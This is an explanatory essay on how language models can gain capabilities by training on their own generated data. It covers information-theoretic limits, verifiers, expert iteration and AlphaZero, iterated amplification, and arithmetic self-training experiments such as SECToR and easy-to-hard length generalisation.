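# How a Model's Own Generated Data Can Teach It New Capabilities

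## What a self-improvement loop is, and where its gains could come from

In a self-improvement loop, a language model generates data, a selection step keeps some of it, and the model trains on the data that was kept. One pass through this cycle is a round, and the model before the first round is the base model. Developers use such loops in mathematics, programming and formal proof, partly because good human-written text may be running short. In some experiments, the trained model solves problems that the base model could not.

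The usual illustration is arithmetic. Suppose a model can add but cannot multiply, and it gets 47 × 36 wrong when it guesses. It can still find the answer, 1,692, by adding thirty-six 47s. Its developers can then train it on the question and answer without the additions, and do the same for thousands of other products. If the training works, the model can then multiply directly, even for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

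A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Sampling means drawing one token after another at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of texts. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, like the thirty-five additions above.

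### The four moves

A round starts with problems. People can write them, a program can generate them (for example, as random pairs of numbers), or the model can invent them. The model then generates answers, often many per problem. It usually does this with an improvement step, which is extra computation, such as written steps, search or voting among samples, that yields better answers than the model gives directly. In the arithmetic example, the improvement step is the repeated addition.

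The next step is to select outputs using a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, a test suite for code, or the model itself. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model checks its own solutions in three stages. First, it infers a question from its answer and compares that with the original question. Then it looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors. Finally, it judges whether the answer is complete. Each stage can run several times, and a single failure in any run keeps the solution out of the training set.

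The last step is training. In the simplest version, developers fine-tune the model on the answers that passed the verifier. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's judgement becomes a number, the reward, and training makes outputs with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) contrasts fine-tuning, where the judgement only decides which samples enter the training set, with reinforcement learning, where it weights every sample's effect on the model, so that wrong answers contribute too.

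### Why the loop looks impossible

Everything in a sampled answer comes from the model's weights, the prompt and random noise. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, therefore appears to imply that training on such answers can't teach the model anything.

The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X; Z), which measures in bits how much knowledge of Z reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let X be the truth about some task, Zₜ the model's weights after round t, and Dₜ the data that the model then generates. If Dₜ depends on X only through Zₜ, and the next model depends on X only through Dₜ, then

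I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

The model's information about the task can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. Random sampling does not help, because it adds variety but no information about the task. In practice, as Li and colleagues point out, finite samples and imperfect training usually make this information fall, and they read model collapse, the decay of models trained repeatedly on model outputs, as the expected result. They saw something similar in a model they were training to judge whether replies met a user's requirements. The judge had to guess the requirements, and each round trained it on its own earlier verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies stayed the same.

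Yet some loops plainly work. There are two ways out, and most successful loops use both.

### Computation makes the implicit explicit

The inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of addition already contain the fact that 47 × 36 is 1,692, so writing it down adds no information. Someone who has only learned to add still has to work out the product, and doing so gives them useful knowledge they didn't have before.

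*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns this intuition into a definition. Of all the programs that can model a body of data within a time limit T, it selects the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. The selected program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure a learner with that much computing power can extract. The expected number of encoding bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to such a learner. Running a deterministic program can increase both quantities, but it can't increase Shannon information.

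The clearest experiment by Finzi and colleagues uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. All the cells update together by a fixed rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost at once because there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the output looked like pure noise. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. So computation can create learnable material, but it doesn't always do so. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity does not make data relevant to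 any particular task.

The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* describes training a language model on games by Stockfish, a powerful chess program, until it plays fast chess fairly well without search. The rules of chess already imply everything in those games, but the model learns the results of Stockfish's calculations from them.

By contrast, a model can't calculate an arbitrary fact, such as a name or a date, that it has never seen. Consistent with this, *Mind the Gap* (2024), a study of models that select among their own outputs, found that most of them did not improve at information retrieval.

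### What a verdict adds, in bits

The other way out is to let something from outside into the loop. If a verifier returns a verdict S that depends on the truth and not only on the model, the bound of Li and colleagues becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The added term is whatever the verdict reveals that the model did not already contain. For a pass/fail check it is small. If an attempt passes with probability p, one verdict carries on average at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits:

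| Chance that an attempt passes | Most that one verdict can add, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

On average, a check that the model passes 99% of the time gives as little information as one it fails 99% of the time. A rare success gives more information than the average result. For example, choosing one answer out of 1,024 can provide up to ten bits, but someone has to look through all 1,024.

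A whole training run therefore gets surprisingly little information from its verifier. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts on them would fit in less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines also tested the idea indirectly by freezing a model's weights and training only a small add-on of about three million numbers. Reinforcement learning worked as well this way as when they trained the entire model.

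Longer tasks provide less information per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take over a million tokens per attempt, where a pass/fail result supplies less than one bit per million tokens generated. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says that the success of reinforcement learning was "pretty mysterious" by this measure.

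Part of the explanation, according to Li and colleagues, is that the few bits a correctness check provides are all relevant to the task. Suppose a theorem has 1,000 acceptable proofs. Training on one reference proof also trains the model to prefer that proof to the other 999, and the roughly ten bits that single it out don't help with the task. A correctness check doesn't include those bits. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reference answers, since it models one as a yes/no signal (did the output match?) although the learner sees the entire text. Still, 40 kilobytes could hardly build mathematical skill from nothing. More plausibly, training on the verdicts selects among abilities and computations that the model already has.

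### Three outcomes that look alike

A loop can raise a model's score in three ways. First, the model may become more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes, going from three correct attempts in ten to nine in ten. Researchers call this sharpening. Second, it may learn to give immediately an answer that used to take a long chain of thought or a search. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a process that uses more computation. Third, it may become able to solve problems that the base model failed however often it tried and however much extra computation it had.

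The multiplying model shows how easily these are confused. Its products are new if only direct answers count, but if it can write out intermediate steps, they are a slow skill made fast, because it could always reach them by repeated addition. Any claim of a new capability therefore depends on what the base model was allowed to do in the comparison. One common allowance is many attempts at each problem, measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

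Working faster can also let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. A model that multiplies in one step can use multiplication as a single line in a longer chain of thought, and so finish calculations that would have been too long to complete by repeated addition.

### Search, games and decomposition

That compounding is the idea behind expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced for the board game Hex. A fast neural network, the apprentice, generates positions by playing against itself. A slow expert, a tree search that plays out thousands of continuations, finds good moves in those positions. The network trains to imitate the expert, and the improved network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger too. In each round, the gap between apprentice and expert limits how much the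 apprentice can gain, and the quality of the imitation determines how much of that gap it closes.

With a trained network guiding it, the search won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the plain search's playouts gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without search, easily beat experts from earlier in training. The final system won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, when both ran 10,000 playouts per move. The stronger MoHex 2.0 was not available for the comparison.

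*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the same cycle at scale in a program called AlphaZero. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses both to produce better move probabilities, which the program uses to choose moves in games against itself. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the search's and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. AlphaZero started from random play with only the rules, and it passed Stockfish at chess after four hours and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. During training, 5,000 specialised processors generated games while 64 trained the network. Nearly all the hardware was used to produce data, as one would expect if the gain came from computation.

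*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explores whether the cycle can run without the kind of scoring rule that games have. In iterated amplification, the paper's method, an expert splits a question into easier subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can handle harder subquestions in the next pass.

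They tried it on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path in a network and applying a permutation many times over. To find where 40 applications of a permutation send an item, the expert asks where 20 applications send it, then where 20 more send the result. A model that has learned to handle 20 applications can therefore supply training data for 40. OpenAI wrote in a summary of the work that combining such pieces into full solutions by hand would take exponentially more effort. The models still learned all five tasks almost as quickly as they did when given correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split and combine questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

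The tasks were convenient, in that a hand-written program stood in for the human expert and received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where a single application sends an item. It remained unclear whether people can split up messy real questions in this way. For language models, the natural replacement for search is the chain of thought, and Zhang and Parkes (2023) used it this way to do addition in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*.

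### Does the filter cap the gains?

*Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2022, describes a hypothetical model that writes short stories, keeps the good ones and trains on them. The post argues that gains would be slight without selection, and that the quality of the filter would set their upper bound, since progress must stop once the filter can no longer distinguish good stories from very good ones.

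The writer gwern replied that the better question was "where is new information coming from?" AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, has no real filter and no such ceiling, because all the complexity of Go is available by running the game. Other loops improve a model by drawing out abilities it already has. OpenAI had made a small version of its model GPT-3 much better at French translation by training it on translations from a large one. Gwern argued that those samples could contain very little French, so the small model must already have had the ability, and the training only made it more likely to use it. Majority voting, which keeps the answer that most samples agree on, works in the same way. Gwern thought that this kind of gain comes essentially once, and that no amount of thinking will give a model the gender of a French noun that it never learned.

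harsimony answered that in self-play the opponent is the filter. Against an opponent who moves at random, a learner soon wins every game and stops improving, and against a superhuman one it loses every game and never starts. This is the table of verdicts again, with nothing to learn at either end. But it assumes that the learner sees only the result. gwern pointed out that a game lost to a superhuman player also contains about 80 examples of excellent moves, and that a program able to work out the rules from games against a random opponent could then practise against itself. Both accepted that a model of fixed size must level off somewhere.

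Later work supports harsimony's view in cases where the filter is an imperfect judge. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that retraining on verified data brings early gains, but the model then converges to the verifier's knowledge, including its errors. The formal result does not yet cover even simple neural networks, though experiments with language models broadly agree with it. A model that judges its own outputs can reach the limit quickly. In *Mind the Gap*, the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement a model gets by selecting among its own outputs, shrank to zero within a few rounds.

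Harsimony's ceiling seems real for a story judged by taste, but the rules of Go and a proof checker remain exact however strong the player or the prover becomes. Their verdicts stop helping the model learn only when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and harder problems or a better opponent can make them useful again.

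## From a slow procedure to a direct answer

A model that can only add can work out 47 × 36 in eight additions instead of thirty-five by splitting 36 into three tens and six ones. Adding six 47s takes five additions and gives 282. Adding three 470s takes two more and gives 1,410. The eighth addition combines these results to give 1,692.

Fewer additions also mean fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose the model gets each addition right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. A chain of n additions then comes out right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 70% for 35 additions and 92% for eight. With longer numbers, the choice of method decides whether the calculation works at all:

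| Method | Steps for 47 × 36 | Chance that all are right | Steps for 4,738 × 3,625 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated addition | 35 | 70% | 3,624 | practically zero |
| Digit by digit, using only addition | 8 | 92% | 15 | 86% |
| Digit by digit, with products by a single digit as one step | 3 | 97% | 7 | 93% |

The last row describes the model after a round of training on products by a single digit, such as 47 × 6. If the model can then give these products directly, and as reliably as it adds, it can compute 47 × 36 with two products and one addition. After another round, products by a two-digit number can become single steps too, so 4,738 × 3,625 also takes only two products and one addition.

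At 92% accuracy, about one training answer in twelve would be wrong. One check, which takes only ten more additions, is to calculate 36 × 47 as well and keep the answer only if the two results agree. Both calculations are right about 83% of the time, and two wrong results will seldom match.

### What addition does not supply

Addition doesn't determine what the sign × means, so someone has to give the model a definition of multiplication or a checker that rewards it for finding one.

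The definition can be very short. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) tested one on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without training it. The prompt contained two worked examples of adding two numbers, one of adding three numbers, and one of turning a product into a sum, as in 3 × 7 = 7 + 7 + 7. Codex did better at multiplication with this prompt than with ordinary sample questions or a normal chain of thought, even though those prompts let it multiply directly. It did much worse when the researchers removed the addition examples. The definition helped because Codex could build on a detailed procedure for adding.

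The slow procedure also produced long calculations. Many did not fit into the 8,000 tokens that Codex could handle at once, and Zhou and colleagues compared the methods only on problems that did. In a separate test, they let Codex multiply a number of up to three digits by a single digit in one step, which it could already do fairly well. This reduces the work for two n-digit numbers from about n² steps to n. Codex then solved 79.7% of problems with seven-digit answers, compared with 5.5% using a normal chain of thought. The gain comes from the same change as in the last row of the table, except that Codex had learned its short products in its original training.

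A checker is a much weaker starting point than a definition. Almost every guess at 47 × 36 is wrong, so checking guesses would provide almost no information. Small products are easier to guess, but a correct answer can fit more than one rule. For example, a model that took × to mean addition would also get 2 × 2 = 4. A checker could work if it covered many small products that the model sometimes gets right by chance, and if the model sometimes tried repeated addition. Reward would then favour repeated addition over procedures that fail on some of the products.

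The halving rule that Christiano and colleagues supplied for repeated permutations would further shorten the calculation of 47 × 36. The model would find 47 × 18 and add the result to itself. It would find 47 × 18 the same way, by doubling 47 × 9, and so on down, using six additions in total. But the model would have to be given the halving rule or discover it.

### SECToR

The closest full experiment, from 2023, is on addition itself. Two earlier results led up to it. One of them, *Show Your Work* (2021), compared models trained on sums alone with models also trained on the written steps of long addition. The models had between two million and a billion parameters (weights), and the sums had up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add with the written steps, but even the largest failed without them.

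In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) had a small language model solve eight-digit sums with written steps, then trained the same model to give its own final answers directly. Its accuracy without steps rose from 0% to 94.7%. They did only one round, on sums of one length.

Zhang and Parkes turned this into a loop called SECToR (Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning). They used ByT5, a model with 582 million parameters that reads text one character at a time, which avoids problems with tokens that contain several digits. At first, the model got only 4% of single-digit sums right, even with ten solved examples in the prompt.

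The model learned two ways of adding. In "fast" addition, it gives the answer at once. Each step of "slow" addition makes the problem one digit shorter. For 141 + 123, the model adds the last digits, 1 and 3, writes down 4 as the last digit of the answer, and has 14 + 12 left to solve. If there is a carry, it adds an extra 1 to the remaining problem. To finish the sum, the model must either take more slow steps or switch to fast addition.

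Training started with about half a million correct examples of fast and slow addition, generated by a script, with numbers of one to six digits. From three digits on, the researchers added longer numbers only after the model scored at least 75% on fast problems and 100% on slow ones at the current length. By the end of this phase, its slow steps were almost perfect on seven-digit numbers, which it had never seen, but its fast answers at that length were still poor. After that, the model generated all further training data itself, with no outside check on its answers.

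The model could easily write new slow examples itself. For fast examples, Zhang and Parkes used a method called simplify-then-guess. Given an eight-digit sum, the model takes one slow step and guesses the answer to the seven-digit sum that is left. Then it takes another slow step and guesses again from the six-digit sum, and so on until it has five guesses at the full answer. The method keeps the most common guess. A mistake in the fourth step doesn't affect the first three guesses, whereas one mistake in a slow calculation that runs all the way down to single digits spoils the result.

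The model also solved every sum in both orders, a + b and b + a, and the researchers discarded the pair if the answers differed. The remaining problems formed the next training set, which had about 3,000 fast and 1,000 slow problems of the new length, plus smaller quantities of shorter problems so that the model would not forget how to solve them. If the updated model passed the test, the next round moved on to numbers with one more digit.

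The loop ran for 22 rounds, from 7 digits to 28, and failed at 29. The final model could still add 29-digit numbers directly with at least 98% accuracy, on 100 test problems per length. Beyond that its accuracy fell quickly:

| Digits | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| 1–29 | 98–100% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 31 | 79% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 33 | 26% |
| 34 | 2% |
| 35 or more | 0% |

At 30 digits, accuracy hardly depended on how many carries a sum required, so the model was not solving only the easy sums. But accuracy collapsed when the numbers were a few digits longer, which suggests that the model had learned to add numbers of certain lengths rather than a rule that works at any length.

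A smaller ByT5 with 300 million parameters needed a longer initial training phase, with almost four million correct examples of up to eight digits. The loop then took it from 8 to 24 digits and failed at 25, although the last version could still add 25-digit numbers with 91% accuracy. In another run of the larger model, the script supplied sums of only up to five digits, and the loop reached 21 digits. With so few runs, it is hard to tell how much these differences mean.

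Zhang and Parkes attribute the end of training to accumulated errors. The vote and the swapped sum let some wrong answers through, the next model learned from them, and its own answers became less reliable. They call this error avalanching, and suspect that training would go further with a larger model or a stricter check on the answers. The strict test probably also contributed, since one wrong answer among 128 problems solved the slow way was enough to hold a model back. That may explain why the loop failed at a length where fast addition worked almost perfectly.

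The model produced all the training answers after the sixth digit, but people chose the slow procedure, the vote, the swapped sum and the pass mark. The loop needed little outside data but a lot of computation to produce each new training set.

### Why the next round can go further

At the start of self-training, the model would have needed 23 slow steps to reduce a 29-digit sum to a six-digit sum it could answer directly, and the first step would have involved numbers almost five times as long as any in its training data. After the training round for 28-digit sums, it needed only one slow step. Each round lets the model answer longer sums directly, so the written calculation that produces the next training set never has to get longer.

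The slow steps improved as well, because each round also included slow examples at the new length. In both main runs, the range of sums that the model could solve with written steps kept growing after the outside examples stopped. The loop needs this growth to continue. Snell and colleagues note that a model trained on its own answers from a more helpful prompt generally can't become more accurate without that prompt than it was with it. Another round therefore helps only if the updated model, using written steps again, can solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

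Zhang and Parkes therefore describe chain of thought as a policy improvement operator, a term from reinforcement learning for a procedure that takes any way of choosing actions and returns a better one. Tree search plays this role in AlphaZero. They also compare the five guesses to how AlphaZero stops its search at a certain depth and uses its network to estimate the result from there. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero's search follows the exact rules of the game, while a chain of thought is only as reliable as the model writing it. The word "operator" also suggests that improvement is guaranteed, but with written steps, researchers have to test for it in each experiment.

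Christiano and colleagues measured the gap over many levels. In their permutation task, splitting a question and combining the model's answers was always more accurate than asking the model directly, since the model was training to imitate those combined answers. But at each new level, the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's direct answers one level below, because a combined answer depends on several direct answers all being right. If direct answers are 98% accurate and a harder question needs two of them, about 96% of the new training answers will be correct. Training has to make up for this loss, or it will accumulate from level to level. Their curriculum increased the problem size only when the model could predict at least 85% of its current training answers.

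### Removing the written steps

For addition, SECToR could drop the written steps from the training data all at once. The model could already add numbers of a given length directly and only had to learn to add numbers one digit longer. Multiplication is harder to learn when the steps are dropped all at once, even if every answer in the training data is correct.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, using only questions and correct answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. Training it for several times as long made no difference, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. A self-improvement loop that produced perfect answers and trained the same network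 only on those would have the same problem.

The reason becomes clear from long multiplication. For 47 × 36, the last digit comes from 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4. The next comes from 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 plus the carry, which makes 49, so write 9 and carry 4. Then 4 × 3 plus the carry makes 16, which gives the leading digits of 1,692. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, the digit cₖ of the answer and the carry rₖ are

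sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

In multiplication, carries make digit k of the result, counting from zero on the right, depend on all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products. In addition, a digit depends on the two digits above it and on a carry that seldom comes from far away. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) makes this difference precise by measuring how sensitive each output digit is to changes in the input. That sensitivity stays low for addition. Transformers can in principle express both operations, but they learn addition much better. SECToR's success with addition therefore doesn't show that the same method would work for multiplication.

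The network that failed quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and then the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern for products of a 40-digit number and a single digit. The transformers learned the digits from both ends inwards, whatever order the researchers wrote them in. People multiply on paper from right to left, so a network that learns to answer directly doesn't seem to acquire a shortened version of the written method.

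Removing the written steps gradually helps a model learn to answer directly. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with a model that writes out long multiplication in full. With each pass through the training data, they delete another eight tokens from the beginning of the written steps, until only the question and the answer remain. At every stage, the model has to compute slightly more internally. With this method GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. It ran eleven times as fast as when it wrote the full steps, which take up 246 tokens for numbers of that length. The same model trained on answers alone multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 29% of the time and almost never got longer ones right.

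Bai and colleagues applied the method to their small network, which then reached 100% accuracy on four-digit products, and examined how it computed them. The network has two layers of attention heads, components that gather information from earlier positions in the text. Each head in the first layer takes one digit from each number and stores a representation of their product at the current position. Before the network writes each digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the stored products needed to compute it. The researchers could also read the running total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, from this network's internal activity far more accurately than from that of the network that had failed. The network represented the ten digits as two pentagons, with the even digits at the corners of one and the odd digits at the corners of the other.

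So the small network had enough capacity to multiply, but it did not find the solution when trained on answers alone. To confirm this, Bai and colleagues trained a new network without written steps but also had it predict the running total at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. The running totals are still intermediate results, but the network predicts them as numbers instead of writing them out as text. In a self-improvement loop, the model could get these totals from its own slow calculations.

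Other researchers have trained models to multiply directly in different ways. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of arithmetic, which got 95% of four-digit products right without steps. They also cite work in which GPT-2 Small learned products of up to fourteen digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that separators in the text help a transformer learn to carry. Its million training problems included extra products with many carries, because randomly chosen numbers seldom produce that many.

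*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and argues that the difficulty is an artefact of writing numbers in a single line. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The argument is convincing for multiplication, but a language model still faces the obstacle because it reads and writes text in a line. People also had to design the grid, which already contains a good part of the solution. Of all these remedies, the mixture of short and long problems would fit most easily into a loop, because the loop's earlier rounds produce short products anyway.

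Gradual removal has its own limits. GPT-2 Small could not learn to handle eleven-digit numbers without writing any steps, though with some steps removed it still got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote them all. Deleting sixteen tokens at a time instead of eight made training fail on seven-digit numbers. In one comparison with a faster schedule, two runs differed only in their random starting point, but only one learned the task. Deleting steps from the end worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning, perhaps because the model can spread the work of the early steps over the whole question, while the late steps depend on earlier results and leave it only a few positions to work in.

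The results were weaker on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems in which the steps differ from one problem to the next:

| Model | With written steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |

Phi-3 performed best of the three with written steps and gained almost nothing from removing them gradually. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had similarly mixed results in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, where they trained models to directly give answers the models had reached with slower methods, such as rewording a question before answering it. This worked for several methods, but The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reports that it failed for chain of thought.

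Some such limit is unavoidable, because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential operations before each digit of an answer. But a loop does not need to remove every step. A model that can multiply by a single digit directly can write out the rest of a long multiplication in a few lines.

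### From addition alone to multiplication

No published experiment appears to have taken a language model that could add but not multiply and trained it on its own calculations until it could multiply directly. Zhang and Parkes called multiplication an open question in 2023, and as of December 2026 the standard illustration of self-improvement still seems to be a thought experiment.

Some experiments come close to the illustration. In *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026), a learner first learns addition as a program that repeats a simple step. It then learns to multiply by opening containers one at a time and adding the contents of each to a running total until no containers are left. This is repeated addition, and it builds on simpler skills as the illustration requires. But the machine learns from a teacher, who also introduces the containers,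 and the result is still a slow procedure.

*Neural Arithmetic Expression Calculator* (2018) used reinforcement learning to assemble multiplication from simpler operations, because learning the whole hierarchy of operations from scratch was difficult. Those operations included single-digit products, which the model in the illustration would have to compute by adding. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) does train a model on multiplications it has worked out itself, but starts from correct examples of up to five digits with the steps written out.

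Each part of the illustration works in some form. Codex turned products into sums after one example, SECToR trained on its own slow answers for 22 rounds, and GPT-2 Small learned to do long multiplication without writing out the steps. To combine these parts, researchers would need a model that can add reliably but has never learned any products. Most language models are unsuitable because their training text almost certainly includes times tables, so a gain in multiplication might come partly from products they had already read. A small model trained from scratch only on sums would avoid this problem, if it could also follow a definition of multiplication.

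## Moving from easy problems to slightly harder ones

In SECToR, the model uses extra written steps to work out the training answers for longer sums. Training a model on its own answers can also work without these extra steps. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to ten digits often gets some eleven-digit sums right when it answers them directly. If it then trains on its own eleven-digit answers, it may start to get twelve-digit sums right, and it can train on those in the next round.

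A few million correct sums of up to ten digits already contain the rule for adding numbers of any length, so later training rounds only extend the model's use of that rule to longer numbers.

### The algorithm

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues tested such a loop on arithmetic, copying and mazes. It needs a numerical scale of difficulty, such as the number of digits, and works as follows:

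1. A script produces D₀, a set of problems of difficulty up to d₀ with correct answers. Training on D₀ gives the base model M₀.
2. In round r, the script produces new problems at the next difficulty, without answers. The latest model answers them, which gives the set Dᵣ = {(x, Mᵣ₋₁(x))}.
3. The model trains further on D₀, D₁, …, Dᵣ together and becomes Mᵣ. Half of the examples it sees come from Dᵣ and the rest from the older sets.

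The 50% weight matters because the new sets are small. Lee and colleagues usually started with two million correct examples and added 50,000 self-generated ones per round. Without the weight, the new problems would make up only about 2% of the training data in the first round. The other half comes from older data, so the model keeps training on the original correct answers throughout.

Their model was a transformer with 14 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. It had no positional encoding, the signal that normally tells a transformer where each token stands in the text. The results were:

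| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Range after self-training | Filter on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | no |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | over 120 digits | no |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | about 75 digits | yes |
| Finding a path through a maze | 9 hops | 30 hops | yes |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 10 by 10 digits | yes |

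In reverse addition, numbers start with their last digit, so 47 + 36 = 83 becomes 74 + 63 = 38. The model can then write each digit of the answer using one digit from each number and the latest carry. In ordinary addition, it has to write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on the last ones. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000.

Accuracy on ordinary addition was still above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds, whereas SECToR stopped at 29 digits with a much larger model. The comparison is loose, since SECToR started from shorter sums and fewer correct examples.

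The mazes were loop-free networks of 30 numbered points. The model received a list of connections and had to write the path between two points. The paths got one hop longer each round. In a second version, the paths stayed at nine hops and the mazes grew by three points per round.

Because random sums seldom contain long chains of carries, Lee and colleagues built a separate test with at least 500 sums for each chain length. They tested models that had started with sums of up to ten digits and gone through ten rounds. The model was almost perfect at reverse addition even when a carry ran through 20 digits, but accuracy in ordinary addition fell to 80% on the longest chains.

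### Multiplication, one operand at a time

For multiplication, the researchers supplied five million correct products of numbers with up to five digits each. The answers included the partial products, again with all digits reversed. In this format, 47 × 36 would be

74\*63=282+0141=2961

Here 282 is 47 × 6, and 0141 is 1,410 (47 × 30) written backwards. Longer calculations also include a running total after each addition. The model therefore starts with multiplication by a single digit as one step, and has to learn to organise more and larger steps.

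Moving straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 digit multiplication worked poorly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one operand at a time. They first added 6-by-1 and 1-by-6 problems, then 6-by-2 and 2-by-6, and so on up to 6-by-6. Reaching six digits takes six rounds and reaching seven takes seven more, so reaching 10-by-10 takes 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 40 rounds. The researchers count 41, apparently including the initial training on correct products.

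A faster schedule introduced several new sizes at once, and more of them in later rounds. It reached 10-by-10 products in 19 rounds, with perfect accuracy on the test problems.

The final model still writes out its partial products, so it has learned to carry out longer calculations rather than to multiply directly. Lee and colleagues suggest adding Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing written steps, but did not test the combination.

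### Why the steps can grow

In copying and reverse addition, the problem lengths the model could handle grew faster than the lengths in its training data. Each round added only one digit to the training problems. After each round, Lee and colleagues counted how many lengths beyond the training data the model could handle with over 99% accuracy, and this count rose roughly linearly.

So if a model has trained on problems of up to n digits, it can handle about a + bn further digits, for some constants a and b. A schedule that uses this whole range in the next round takes the training length from n to

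n + a + bn = (1 + b)n + a.

Each round then multiplies the length instead of adding a fixed amount. If b were 0.1 and a were zero, going from 10 to 100 digits would take about 25 rounds, instead of 90 at one digit per round. Lee and colleagues tried such a schedule on both tasks, and the model reached long problems in far fewer rounds. They don't explain why the range grows, but one plausible reason is that an extra digit is a much smaller proportional change to an 80-digit problem than to a 10-digit one.

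To choose the next lengths in the fast schedule for these two tasks, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on test problems with known answers, which a real loop might not have. For sums, a script can provide those answers, but it could also provide the training answers. For problems without known answers, developers would need an indirect measure of how difficult a problem the model can solve, perhaps how often several models agree.

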